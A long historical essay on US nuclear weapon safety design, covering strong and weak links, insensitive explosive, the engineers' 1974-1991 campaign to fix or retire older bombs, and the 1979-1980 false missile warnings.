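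Incompatibility means that the strong link must operate only on a signal that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. Older safety switches turned when they received 28 volts, which was available throughout the aircraft. In 1966 and 1967 Peurifoy, the engineer who had championed flight sensors, argued for devices that needed a distinctive signal instead. ENDS adopted this idea as the unique signal, a fixed pattern that, by Elliott's account, generally has 24 steps. Each correct step moves the mechanism forward, and a single wrong step locks it permanently in the safe position.

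If each step can take either of two forms, there are nearly 17 million possible patterns, so a random series of pulses would have one chance in 17 million of operating the switch. But electrical faults are seldom random. A loose wire or a chattering relay may repeat the same pulse many times, so designers have to choose a pattern with little regularity. They also keep the pattern out of the weapon until the crew arms it, so that a short circuit cannot release a stored copy.

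A unique signal would protect against accidents even if everyone knew it, because a fire or crash could reproduce it only by chance. The code for a permissive action link, by contrast, must be secret because it has to stop a person.

Designers can also use unusual forms of energy. Some strong links pass energy through magnetic parts or optical fibers instead of ordinary electrical contacts, which makes common stray currents less likely to get through.

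Inoperability covers accidents severe enough to destroy the barrier. No barrier can survive every fire, so designers make sure that a vital part inside the exclusion region, called the weak link, fails before the barrier does. The weak link may contain a material that melts at a known and fairly low temperature, after which the weapon cannot detonate. Engineers can predict when a material will melt much more confidently than they can predict the path of current through a burning circuit board.

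### A weapon in a fire

Suppose that a bomb is hanging from a burning aircraft. Its weak link is a capacitor, which stores the charge for the detonators and stops working when its insulating film melts at 250 degrees Celsius. Its strong link and barrier hold until 600 degrees. These figures are invented, but they show why the order of failure matters:

1. After 5 minutes, the cables outside the exclusion region have charred, and 28 volts from the aircraft reaches the strong link. It is not the correct pattern, so the strong link stays safe.
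2. After 12 minutes, the parts inside reach 250 degrees. The capacitor's film melts, and the capacitor can no longer hold a charge. Cooling does not repair it.
3. After 25 minutes, the strong link reaches 600 degrees and fails. Stray current may now get through, but there is no working capacitor for it to charge.

If the two temperatures were reversed, the strong link would fail after 12 minutes, and the bomb would be dangerous until the capacitor failed at 25 minutes. During those 13 minutes, stray current could enter, charge the capacitor and perhaps fire the detonators.

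Flames may heat one side of a weapon faster than the other, in which case the strong link could reach 600 degrees before the weak link reached 250. Designers therefore need a wide gap between the two temperatures, and placing the links close together helps them heat at a similar rate. A crash can crush the barrier without heating anything, so Sandia also encourages weak links that fail under impact or crushing, according to Weaver.

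By March 1973 Stevens thought the new approach had removed the need for better numerical descriptions of accidents. Engineers did not have to know how hot a fire would get or how long it would last, provided the parts failed in the right order.

### Keeping the plutonium in place

Strong and weak links control only the electrical path to the detonators. In a fire, the conventional explosive might still detonate by itself and scatter plutonium. Stevens gave this hazard little attention in his first review of the field, and Howard, who had personal experience of the Palomares accident, told him this was unsatisfactory. The public was also worried. When the Army announced sites for antiballistic missiles, university groups near Chicago and Boston pressed it about safety. In January 1969 the program's manager arranged for a joint advisory group on the subject, and plutonium became the main concern.

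In a project called CRESCENT, which ran from 1968 to 1970, Sandia and Los Alamos tried to design a bomb that could survive a crash without its explosive detonating. They planned to put the vital parts inside a very strong, insulated case. Their studies showed that the case would make the bomb heavier and several inches wider, which the Air Force was unlikely to accept. The project also produced an early safety switch that needed a train of pulses to operate, along with aircraft equipment to send them.

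Stevens also looked into a mechanism that would deliberately set off the explosive in a severe accident. This would rule out a nuclear explosion but cause some contamination. He asked a small group how much risk of contamination the public would accept in exchange, and the group concluded that the limit would have to be so strict that no practical design could meet it.

Insensitive high explosive was more promising, and Sandia and Los Alamos recommended it in 1972. Fire or impact with the ground is very unlikely to detonate it. Elliott argues that it would have kept the plutonium inside the bombs at Palomares and Thule. The aircraft at Thule burned for about twenty minutes, which is too short for a jet-fuel fire to set off modern insensitive explosive. But the bombs there also struck the ice at high speed, and Elliott does not show that the explosive would have withstood both the impact and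 the fire.

Insensitive explosive releases less energy for its weight, so a weapon needs more of it. According to Elliott, designers considered it for the W88, a submarine missile warhead, but rejected it because of size and weight.

A fire can spread plutonium even if the explosive never detonates. Plutonium melts at about 640 degrees Celsius, and burning jet fuel can reach about 1,000. A fire-resistant pit encloses the plutonium in a metal shell with a higher melting point, which keeps molten plutonium from escaping. The shell cannot contain the plutonium if the explosive around it detonates, so the shell is most useful alongside insensitive explosive. By Elliott's count, the only American weapons with both in about 2005 were the B83 bomb and the W87 missile warhead.

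| Feature | Hazard it reduces | Hazard that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Strong link and unique signal | Stray current firing the detonators | Fire or impact setting off the explosive directly |
| Weak link | Stray current firing the detonators after the barrier has failed | Fire or impact setting off the explosive directly |
| One-point safety | A nuclear explosion when the explosive detonates at one point | Plutonium scattered by the blast |
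| Insensitive high explosive | Fire or impact setting off the explosive | Plutonium released by burning |
| Fire-resistant pit | Plutonium released by burning | Plutonium scattered by a blast |

### What the designs take for granted

Engineers cannot test a safety system in a million fires or wait for a million accidents, so Sandia divides the requirement among several safety subsystems. Weaver explains that if two subsystems each fail in one accident out of 1,000, the chance that both fail is one in a million, and a third with the same failure rate lowers it to one in a billion. Donnell writes that a weapon needs at least three subsystems, usually two for accidents and one for normal conditions.

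Multiplying the failure probabilities is valid only if the subsystems fail independently. If one accident in 10,000 includes a blow hard enough to defeat both of the subsystems meant for accidents, the chance that both fail is at least one in 10,000, however well each performs in other accidents. That is 100 times Walske's limit. The Joint Chiefs had overlooked the same problem before Goldsboro. To make a shared failure less likely, designers usually put two strong links of different construction in series. Weaver acknowledges that independence becomes harder to achieve as a weapon becomes more complex.

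Without other evidence, engineers would need about 3,000 tests without a failure to support even a claim of one in 1,000. They rely mainly on known physical properties, such as melting points, and use a smaller number of tests to check their reasoning. This is much better support than 23 fires that ended well by luck, but the one-in-a-million figure still depends partly on a judgment about how well they understand the hardware.

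Designers also have to trust that the factory built what they designed. A weak link made of the wrong plastic might look perfect but fail at the wrong temperature, and inspectors often cannot check how a part behaves in an accident without destroying it. The laboratories therefore keep unusually tight control over changes to safety parts and their manufacture, and test samples while a weapon is in the stockpile.

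The protection also ends once the crew sends the unique signal. The strong links then no longer block the arming energy, so a crash shortly after the signal is far more dangerous than one just before it.

The conventional explosive is a more basic problem. If an accident set it off at several points at once, the strong links would make no difference, and one-point safety might not prevent a nuclear explosion. Donnell wrote in 2011 that the government still had not developed design requirements for this case, although designers had to evaluate it.

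### Where probabilities came back

Stevens distrusted numerical estimates of what would happen inside a weapon, but in 1969 he proposed that the Atomic Energy Commission build a probabilistic model of each operation with nuclear weapons, so that it could spend money where it would reduce the most risk. In this method, later known as probabilistic risk assessment, an analyst lists the ways an accident could develop, estimates how often each step would happen, and combines those estimates with the harm that would result. Officials at the Commission's headquarters did not act on the proposal for several years.

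Transport shows why the method is useful. In a hypothetical example, an aircraft carrying weapons crashes on one flight in a million, and half the crashes scatter plutonium. A truck has a serious accident on one trip in 10,000, but one in 1,000 of those accidents scatters plutonium. Per trip, the truck has 100 times as many accidents but a fifth of the risk of contamination. Rough estimates are enough for this comparison, since trucks remain the safer choice unless the ratio of the two risks is wrong by more than a factor of five.

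Officials faced a real choice of this kind in the 1970s. The Defense Department had directed its forces to move weapons by air as much as possible, partly to protect them from thieves and terrorists. But a study of the civilian agency's own shipments, described in a government paper that Stevens reprints, found that air transport seemed to carry the highest risk of contamination. Better security could therefore mean a greater risk of plutonium dispersal, and officials could not weigh the two without some estimate of each.

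Analysts also applied the method to nuclear power plants in the mid-1970s, and in 1994 a working group led by the Energy Department proposed using it more widely for weapons. Stevens, by then a retired consultant, objected strongly. He feared that the method would replace arguments from physical principles and favor analyses that were easy to defend to outside reviewers. He was also annoyed that the group called such methods relatively new to nuclear weapons, because he could document their use since 1955.

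He had helped create the approach he was defending, but his distinction is sound. Analysts can estimate how often trucks crash from records of many thousands of crashes, whereas they have no such records of charred wiring bypassing a safety switch.

Sandia now uses some of the same tools in a more limited way. Donnell describes engineers drawing fault trees to find the parts whose failure alone could make a weapon unsafe, then controlling the design and manufacture of those parts more strictly. They can do this without assigning probabilities.

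## 1974 to 1991: the engineers' campaign to fix or retire older weapons

### The Fowler letter

By 1973 Sandia knew how to design a weapon that would fail safely in a fire, but no weapon in the stockpile used such a design. That September Bob Peurifoy became the laboratory's director of weapon development. He reviewed the stockpile using what Stan Spray's division had learned from burned circuit boards, and by the end of the year had decided that the weapons on aircraft were the most dangerous. Many of them sat on fueled planes beside runways, exposed to fire or collision. He proposed refitting four older types of bomb, including the Mark 28, with strong links, weak links and exclusion regions.

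His vice president, Glenn Fowler, agreed and arranged a briefing for Sandia's top managers on February 1, 1974. Stevens writes that their reactions ranged from indifference to direct opposition. Two other vice presidents argued that a refit would imply that Sandia had been imperfect, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the laboratory should spend its resources on research. Their view prevailed. Jack Howard, who had set up the safety department six years earlier, apparently took no side.

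In April Fowler and Peurifoy took the proposal to Major General Ernest Graves, who ran the weapons program at the Atomic Energy Commission. He listened but made no commitment, so they decided to put their concerns on the record. Charlie Burks, a department manager at Sandia, drafted a letter to Graves, and Fowler signed it on November 15, 1974. In Stevens's summary, it asked for three things:

1. Over the next ten years, the government should retire or refit seven types of air-delivered weapon and replace four others with new weapons that had the modern safety design.
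2. Until then, officials should tell the secretary of defense about the risks of keeping these weapons on quick reaction alert.
3. The Commission should recommend limiting such alerts to missions "absolutely required for national security reasons."

The third request needed no new hardware and could have reduced the danger within days. It was also the hardest for the armed services to accept, because they would have had to justify keeping each of these weapons on alert.

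Some people at the Pentagon called Sandia's letter the "Halloween letter" because it supposedly shocked Don Cotter, the defense secretary's assistant for atomic energy. Cotter had worked at Sandia, where he had helped bring the first coded switch to Harold Agnew's attention. He now had to answer his former employer's warning that many of the country's deployed bombs were unsafe.

### The burned-board briefings

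Officials responded by asking for detailed safety studies of each weapon, which Stevens considers mostly a delaying tactic. Cotter and Graves also visited Sandia, where Spray showed them his damaged weapon parts, including some from real accidents. Stevens, apparently relying on what others told him, says both men reacted so angrily that their comments "defied reason." Even so, the visit soon led Cotter's executive secretary, Colonel Richard Brodie, to arrange for insensitive high explosive to be mandatory in the B77, the only new bomb then in development.

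Spray's presentation became known as the burned-board briefing. Stevens estimated in mid-1985 that Sandia had given it about 245 times since January 1975, to about 2,200 people. Only about 800 of them came from outside the laboratory, including secretaries of the military departments, generals, admirals and members of the Air Force's scientific advisory board. The rest worked at Sandia, whose own managers had rejected the first proposal. By 1990 about 5,000 people had seen the briefing.

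The government formally responded to the Fowler letter with a joint study of the whole stockpile, which the armed services and the civilian agency began in May 1975. Spray and a colleague, Jay Grear, persuaded the working groups to use one definition of modern safety standards and one scale for rating how weapons would respond to an accident. They also ranked accidents by severity and likelihood so that officials could decide what to fix first. For a missile warhead, for example, a crash followed by a fire ranked near the top, and an electric power problem in a maintenance building ranked much lower.

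The groups reached the same basic finding as Sandia, that nobody could predict how the older weapons would behave in a severe accident. The services found it hard to dismiss this as Sandia's opinion, because their own specialists had helped produce the results. Stevens praises the services for choosing those specialists on the basis of technical competence.

### The 1977 plan

Brodie retired from the Air Force, joined Sandia and began drawing up a schedule for acting on this finding. His fall 1977 plan dealt with the worst problems first. For each weapon he proposed a refit, early retirement or replacement, and he kept the work within the capacity the laboratories and factories already expected to have.

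The Energy Department sent the plan to the Pentagon in September 1978. By March 1979 the Pentagon had endorsed the plan's goal in principle but said it preferred replacing weapons to refitting them. It would consider refits only if they did not interfere with producing new weapons. It accepted two of the proposed refits, asked for more study of ten other weapon systems and recommended leaving out 17 more.

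The program was short of money even for work the Pentagon had accepted. In April 1980 Sandia's president, Morgan Sparks, told the House Armed Services Committee that the budget did not include the funds the program had requested. Stevens had drafted the testimony, partly out of frustration that nobody in Washington seemed determined to see the program through.

The government undertook only three hardware refits. It met the plan's goals for six weapons, in some cases by deploying them elsewhere or retiring them early. The Mark 28 was on Peurifoy's list in 1973, but the first modified bombs did not appear until about ten years later.

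### The case against refitting

The strongest argument for leaving the old bombs alone was that they would soon be gone, but when replacements were delayed, a series of individually reasonable refusals could leave a bomb unchanged for most of its remaining life. Suppose a bomb is due for replacement in five years and a refit takes three years to design and install. The refit would provide only two years of protection, and it would occupy factories that could be building the safer replacement, so an official could reasonably refuse it. But if the replacement slips by five years and then by another five, the old bomb serves for fifteen years, and the refit would have made it safer for twelve of them.

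*Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), written by a panel of physicists for the House Armed Services Committee, found that the United States had kept many older weapons because it expected to acquire new ones. In a 1979 letter, Cotter's successor, James Wade, had set the policy of giving new weapons priority within a limited budget.

Another objection was that Sandia's evidence was weak. The Air Force's inspector general, Major General Howard Leaf, asked a consultant, Harold Smith, to examine the claim that older weapons behaved unpredictably in severe accidents. Smith concluded that their behavior was highly predictable. He argued that a burning weapon would become a dud because its circuits would short to ground, and he considered this a question of reliability more than of safety.

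Stevens calls this opinion "incredibly naïve," since Spray's group had already shown that this assumption did not always hold. Smith may still have been right about most fires. Suppose that short circuits disable a burning weapon 999 times out of 1,000. The weapon would meet the one-in-a-million limit that Carl Walske had set in 1968 only if at most one in 1,000 of the remaining cases led to a nuclear explosion, and nobody had evidence that the risk was that low.

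But Sandia had no evidence that any particular bomb was likely to explode, so the disagreement was largely about the burden of proof. Pentagon officials wanted proof of danger before they spent money on a weapon that had been in service for years without exploding. The engineers thought no one should keep such a weapon beside a runway without first showing that it was safe.

### Resistance inside the civilian program

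The Energy Department and its laboratories were supposed to balance the military's interest in readiness, but some of the resistance to the safety campaign came from them. When the B77 bomb became extremely expensive in 1977, the Livermore laboratory, which had designed its nuclear explosive, blamed Sandia's safety system for pricing new weapons "out of the market." The department canceled the bomb that December. Later reviews found that the cost came from the many new technologies used throughout the design. Livermore had meanwhile begun developing its own safety devices.

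Operating rules could cancel the benefit of a safer design, as in the case of another bomb, the B61-5. It was the first bomb with most of the new features and went into production in late 1977. The F-4 fighter-bomber, one of the aircraft that would carry it, was too old to send the signals the bomb was supposed to receive after takeoff, so the Air Force had required a switch on the outside of the bomb that bypassed one of its two main safety components. Ground crews were to set the bypass when they loaded the bomb and leave it set while the aircraft stood on alert.

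Sandia objected that this removed the protection when it was most needed. Electrical faults in F-4s had sent stray voltages toward bombs several times in the previous four years, and one had operated a bomb's safety component. The Energy Department's military applications office took offense. It told Sandia to stop writing to it directly and to send comments through the field office in Albuquerque, which had already approved the interim rules.

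A review team then visited a base in West Germany and recommended approval. Leon Smith, a Sandia director, gave a separate technical opinion that crews could meet the same deadline if they waited until the last opportunity before takeoff to set the bypass. Sandia did not pursue the matter, partly because the F-4 would soon be withdrawn from its nuclear mission. Its managers thus accepted an argument about the F-4 that they were disputing when it was applied to the older bombs.

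The engineers were also losing supporters in Washington. Congress abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1977, and that year Cotter cut his nuclear safety staff from three officers to one to save money. Stevens later wrote a paper about ten people he called "lions," who had sustained the civilian program and had since retired or moved on. The people who knew why the safeguards existed were leaving, and their successors had other priorities. Stevens saw no sign of a conspiracy to weaken safety.

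### September 1980

Two accidents in one week made the danger harder to ignore. In the first, on September 15, 1980, a B-52 engine caught fire during an alert exercise at Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota. The bomber was carrying Mark 28 bombs and SRAM-As, short-range nuclear missiles for attacking targets such as air defenses. The fire burned for about three hours, with a strong wind blowing the flames away from the weapons, until a civilian fire inspector climbed into the cockpit and shut off the fuel.

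Three days later, an airman working on a Titan II missile near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy wrench socket. It fell down the silo, bounced and punctured a fuel tank. The crew evacuated, and the fuel vapor exploded about eight and a half hours after the puncture. The blast killed one airman, injured 21 others and threw the missile's 9-megaton warhead out of the silo. According to the Defense Department's account, recovery teams found the warhead intact, and there was no radioactive contamination.

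Peurifoy, who had been warning about older weapons for seven years, went to Damascus as Sandia's technical adviser. The accident there was the country's most serious involving a nuclear weapon since Thule. The adviser's job had previously belonged to a more junior specialist, but that summer Stevens had suggested that a director of weapon development should go to such accidents.

The fire at Grand Forks was stronger evidence for the Fowler letter than the Damascus accident, though the press paid far more attention to Damascus. The letter concerned weapons on aircraft, and the bomber that caught fire at Grand Forks was carrying two of them during a routine alert drill. Damascus involved a missile, and the modern safety design would not have stopped its fuel from exploding. Neither accident produced a nuclear explosion or scattered plutonium, which defenders of the old weapons could cite in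 their favor, but at Grand Forks this was largely because of the wind.

The accidents led to some quick changes. Peurifoy and his colleagues, who had first briefed General Leaf in June 1980, briefed him again in January 1981. The Air Force then improved firefighting at its bomber bases and changed how crews on alert started their engines. These measures cost much less than refitting thousands of weapons and made a long fire near a bomb less likely, but firefighters could do little if a landing aircraft crashed into a line of loaded bombers.

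The Energy Department's military applications office responded to Damascus by asking the laboratories for material that federal employees could use to brief the public. Stevens helped assemble a package with 117 possible questions and answers and a 243-page summary of the safety features in each weapon. Los Alamos and Livermore preferred something much shorter and more general, and few people used the full version.

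### How the deadlock broke

Outsiders began to take the engineers' side in the mid-1980s. In 1985 a presidential task group under William Clark, a former national security adviser, reviewed how the government managed its nuclear weapons. The group found it "distressing" that officials had known in 1973 how to make the stockpile safer but had not begun to modify weapons until 1984. Congress then created the Nuclear Weapons Council, a senior body that had to consider safety, but two of its three members came from the Defense Department.

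In 1988 the Energy Department asked Gordon Moe to lead a review of weapon safety. His panel wrote that "attention to safety has waned" and that the potential for an accident would remain unacceptably high until officials dealt with the known problems. Moe had once worked at Sandia, so his panel was less independent of the engineers than Clark's had been, but both reached the same conclusion about the delay. Moe's report led to a new safety committee under the Nuclear Weapons Council and to a formal study of the SRAM-A.

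The engineers' concerns also reached Senator John Glenn of Ohio and Admiral James Watkins, who became secretary of energy in 1989. Watkins could take the case for action directly to another cabinet member, bypassing the offices that had held it up for years.

The dispute became public in 1990, in a sequence of events that Kidder traces in his 1991 report for Congress, *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons*. On February 27 the directors of the weapons laboratories raised safety problems at a congressional hearing, whereas sixteen years earlier Sandia's managers had declined even to endorse Peurifoy's proposal. In May the House Armed Services Committee wrote to Watkins about a three-person outside panel led by the Stanford physicist Sidney Drell. Later that month the Washington Post published six articles on the subject by R. Jeffrey Smith.

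On June 8, ten days after the last article, Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney announced that the SRAM-A would come off the bombers on alert. Officials had been hearing warnings about the missile since 1974. According to the Drell panel, specialists worried that a fire might break out while crews were starting engines in a readiness drill, as at Grand Forks, or that an aircraft using the same runway might crash into the loaded bombers. Either accident might scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion.

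The argument about charred circuits had not changed in any important way since 1974, so new evidence about fire cannot explain why Cheney acted when he did. Publicity probably explains why he acted within days, but acting was also easier for him than for his predecessors, because the Berlin Wall had fallen seven months earlier and fewer people believed that the country needed every missile on every alert bomber.

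Faster computers had recently allowed designers to simulate an accidental detonation in three dimensions instead of two. The panel found that some of the earlier two-dimensional calculations had been misleading. The new simulations showed that some warheads in the stockpile carried a greater risk of an unintended nuclear explosion than designers had believed. Sandia's safety system could not remove this risk because it protects only the electrical path.

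### What the Drell panel proposed

The other members of the panel were John Foster, a former director of Livermore, and Charles Townes, a Nobel laureate in physics. The panel thought that part of the problem was who reviewed safety. The military service that would use a weapon chaired the groups that examined it, and most members reported to that service, so an officer might have to criticize a weapon his superiors wanted. A group of this kind had outvoted Stevens's side five to two on the Pershing II countdowns.

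The panel therefore recommended separate "red teams" to look for flaws in each weapon and in how crews handled it. No red team member could belong to the team developing the weapon. If the two teams could not agree, the red team would be able to take the dispute as high as the secretaries of defense and energy. The panel also wanted a senior advisory committee that reported to both secretaries, and it wanted the Energy Department's representative to chair the Nuclear Weapons Council whenever it discussed safety.

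It also tried to settle the old argument about proof by recommending that, in any dispute, the burden should be on showing that a system is safe, and that officials should not be satisfied with "lack of evidence that it is unsafe." Fowler and Peurifoy had taken essentially the same position in 1974.

The panel wanted modern electrical safety systems in the whole stockpile, and insensitive explosive and fire-resistant pits in every bomb and cruise missile that aircraft carried. It gave so much weight to the explosive because, by its figures, conventional explosive can detonate on impact at about 100 miles an hour, while the insensitive kind needs 1,200 miles an hour or more. If the explosive in a typical warhead detonates, it may contaminate about 100 square kilometers, but if the warhead only burns, the area is closer to one.

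The panel was particularly concerned about the Navy's new submarine missile, the Trident II. To fit a long-range missile into a submarine, designers had placed the warheads in a ring around the third-stage rocket motor. The motor's propellant could detonate, and the W88 warheads contained conventional explosive. If someone dropped a missile while loading it, the motor might explode and drive fragments into the sides of several warheads at once, perhaps hitting the explosive in one of them at more than one point.

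The Navy had chosen this arrangement in 1983 for range and explosive power. According to the panel, using insensitive explosive would have meant slightly smaller yields, a range perhaps 10 percent shorter, or seven warheads on each missile instead of eight. A safer propellant in the third stage would have reduced the range by less than 4 percent. The Navy had judged the safety benefit insignificant because it handled the missiles at isolated bases. The panel called for a prompt review of whether to redesign the missile, though it did not say the Navy had been wrong in 1983.

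### Kidder's alternative

Kidder, a physicist at Livermore, wrote his assessment at the request of Senator Edward Kennedy and other members of Congress. They wanted to know how many nuclear tests the safety improvements would require, a question the Drell panel had not considered. The answer also mattered politically, because if every safety problem needed more tests, each one would be an argument against a test ban. In July 1990 the president's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, had told Kennedy that the recent safety problems underscored the importance of testing.

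Kidder graded each warhead by its safety features. Warheads with modern electrical isolation, insensitive explosive and a fire-resistant pit got an A, those with only the first two got a B, and those with only electrical isolation got a C. The worst weapons, including the SRAM-A's warhead and several old bombs, got a D. He then excluded from the list the weapons that the government was already retiring or was likely to withdraw soon. Of the eleven types that remained, two had an A, six a B and three a C, so retirements would remove much of the problem without any new designs.

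He and the Drell panel agreed about what made a weapon dangerous, but they often disagreed about the best remedy:

| Question | Drell panel | Kidder |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs and cruise missiles on aircraft | Build them all with insensitive explosive and fire-resistant pits | In peacetime, do not fly them or keep them on aircraft near active runways, during refueling or while engines are starting |
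| Trident II | Review whether to redesign the missile and its warheads | If necessary, fit fewer warheads of a safer existing type, or put safer nuclear parts into the W88 and change the third-stage propellant |
| Nuclear tests | Not estimated | 10 to 20 to replace the warheads that lacked insensitive explosive |

Kidder's case against rebuilding bombs with fire-resistant pits was strong. The government would have to take apart a large number of weapons, make new pits and probably conduct a nuclear test for each of five types. A crash could still puncture the new pits' shells, and burning rocket propellant could still melt them. Aircraft had been involved in 84 percent of American nuclear weapon accidents, so keeping weapons away from aircraft in peacetime would prevent most of the fires the new pits were meant to withstand, and it would require almost no new hardware.

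However, a rule is easier to reverse than a design. The Drell panel had pointed out that taking the SRAM-A off alert was not enough if the missile stayed in reserve, because crews would load it again in a crisis, when they would be under great stress and an accident would be most dangerous. Kidder's rule left the same gap because it applied only in peacetime. The bombers came off alert altogether in September 1991, two months after he finished his report. This gave the country most of the benefit of his proposal for as long as they stayed off.

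After the Drell report, the Navy also changed how it loaded Trident missiles. Crews stopped loading them with the warheads already attached and instead mounted the warheads once the missile was in its launch tube, so a missile dropped during loading would have no warheads around its motor. This removed the hazard that had worried the panel most, but it did not make the warheads safer in other accidents.

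Greg Mello, who led the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organization in New Mexico, went further than Kidder, arguing that no design changes were warranted. The Navy's new procedure supports part of his case, since it dealt with the main loading hazard without changing the warhead. His conclusion is less convincing for weapons that crews must keep moving by road, sea or air, because even careful rules won't prevent every accident.

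These disagreements reflected different views of when a weapon is safe enough. Stevens thought the government should set a limit, and that designs that met it should compete on cost, size and weight, with no further credit for being "safer." The Drell panel wanted the laboratories to try for designs "as safe as practically achievable" and then decide what sacrifices to accept. Stevens's rule prevents endless spending on safety, but it depends on knowing that a weapon meets the limit, which the panel said nobody could confirm for every possible accident.

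### New weapons and old ones

The engineers had their greatest success with new designs. A project manager could plan for a strong link from the start, so the added cost and weight were part of a weapon the military already wanted. From 1977 on, nearly all new American weapons had modern electrical isolation, and by early 1990, 52 percent of the stockpile had the full system.

The engineers achieved much less with weapons already in service. The three hardware refits were a small part of what they had proposed, and some only partly fixed the weapons. Kidder lists versions of the Mark 28 and B53 bombs dated 1983 and 1988. These must be modified models, because both bombs were much older. He gives each a C-minus because it still lacked full electrical isolation. Most of the other dangerous weapons were not modified before the government retired them.

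In one case that the Drell panel called exemplary, officials modified some nuclear artillery shells soon after learning that the shells had a serious safety flaw. Officials seem to have acted faster on a known flaw in a particular weapon than on Sandia's more general warning that nobody could predict what the older bombs would do.

Insensitive explosive spread more slowly than electrical isolation. Only a quarter of the stockpile had it in early 1990, although in 1978 a Senate committee had strongly recommended it for all future weapons. Kidder gave a C to three warheads, the W76 and W88 on submarine missiles and the W78 on Minuteman. All three lacked insensitive explosive in 1991 and still lacked it in 2025. By then the government had refurbished the two submarine warheads but kept conventional explosive in both. It planned to replace the W78 with the W87-1, a new version of the warhead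 that Kidder graded A, but not before the 2030s.

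## 1979 to 1995: false warnings and the study of accidental war

The locks and safety devices inside a weapon cannot stop a war that begins with a false warning. Several false alarms between 1979 and 1995 reached senior officials in Washington or Moscow. They gave scholars evidence in a long argument about whether any organization, however careful, can manage nuclear weapons safely.

### A few minutes for the president

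American satellites can detect the heat of a missile's engines soon after launch. Ground radars detect the missile later, once it has climbed above the horizon. A Soviet land-based missile would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States. The satellites, which entered service in the early 1970s, gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), compared with about 15 from the first warning radars. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast would arrive much sooner.

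Under launch on warning, the president has to decide within this interval. Officers must first check the warning and reach him, and after he decides they need time to launch the missiles. The National Security Archive (2019) cites a 1975 RAND estimate that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a decision to launch. Suppose satellites give 27 minutes of warning, officers spend five minutes checking it, and they need another five to find the president and explain his options. Allowing seven minutes for the launch, the president in this hypothetical case would have ten minutes to decide. If a submarine's missiles would hit Washington 12 minutes after the first alarm, he would have two. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, understood the real figure to be three to seven minutes.

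The argument for accepting such a short time was that missiles in silos cannot move, so an enemy might hope to destroy them on the ground. Harold Brown, who became Carter's secretary of defense, argued in 1970 that the possibility of launch on warning would make such an attack "relatively risky and unattractive." He later supported adding the option to the war plan.

Opponents of launch on warning had pointed out since about 1960 that commanders can recall bombers but not missiles. By one witness's account, Robert McNamara was furious when a general used launch on warning to justify buying satellites, and told him the country would never do it, even if it had to build 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure enough survived. In 1979 Colonel William Odom of the White House staff warned that the sensors were not good enough to establish that American silos were under attack, and that the American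 missiles would hit Soviet silos that were already empty.

President Reagan's policy was to keep Soviet planners unsure whether the United States would launch on warning, without depending on doing so. That threat was believable only if crews and missiles were ready to carry it out, whatever the president privately intended. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, recalled practicing launch on warning a hundred times between 1972 and 1974.

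### Why one kind of sensor is not enough

Reflected sunlight or a fire can look like a rocket engine on a satellite's sensors, and debris or the moon can look like a missile on radar. In October 1960 the new radar at Thule indicated dozens of Soviet missiles when the moon rose over Norway. Many such errors can be exposed by a second sensor that works on a different physical principle, an approach officials call dual phenomenology. To an infrared satellite, for example, the moon would not have looked like rocket exhaust.

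Designers cannot simply make each sensor less sensitive, because it might then miss a real launch. False indications were therefore routine, and officers dealt with them in telephone conferences at three levels. In a missile display conference, duty officers compared what their sensors showed. A threat assessment conference brought in senior commanders, who could take steps to protect their forces. A missile attack conference would have included the president. After the alarms of June 1980, the Senate Armed Services Committee asked two of its members to investigate, and Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, published these counts:

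| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Not all of these were false alarms. The routine conferences dealt with real events that did not threaten North America, or with changes to the sensors. Only the 147 conferences about possible threats, one every three or four days, considered a possible attack, and four of the alarms went further. One of those four involved real missiles, which a Soviet submarine force fired in a training exercise in March 1980. For a few minutes, one missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

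### Test data on live screens

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD's command post inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, showed a massive Soviet attack. NORAD was the joint American and Canadian command responsible for warning of such attacks. The same picture appeared at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that staff could not dismiss the picture as implausible because it matched what they would have expected from an all-out strike on command centers, bombers and missiles.

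Officers noticed within a minute that sensor data contradicted the warning, according to Brown's secret explanation to Carter in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). The screens showed more than 200 missiles from submarines, but the radars had detected no missiles and the satellites had detected no launches. In less than six minutes, a threat assessment conference had concluded that the attack was not real.

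NORAD was testing new computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow passed into the live display. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators could not reproduce the failure. He did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Even so, the usual explanation is that a technician loaded a training tape into the wrong computer.

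Accounts also conflict about how far the alert went. Ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not on board. Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) reports that bombers and missiles went on full alert, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* gives a similar account. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone to a higher state of alert. Brown had reason to reassure Carter, but he was writing in secret, within two weeks of the alert, to a president who could check the facts, so his account is probably more accurate.

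The most famous part of the story is also doubtful. Robert Gates, a former White House official, wrote in 1996 that Odom called Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. In Gates's account, Brzezinski was a minute from waking Carter when he learned in a third call that it was a false alarm. Gates was repeating what Brzezinski had told him, and three calls are hard to fit into an alarm that lasted under six minutes. Odom did receive a call at four in the morning on October 3, when a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile off Oregon. *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2022) quotes his account of wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes." Someone may have confused the two alarms in memory.

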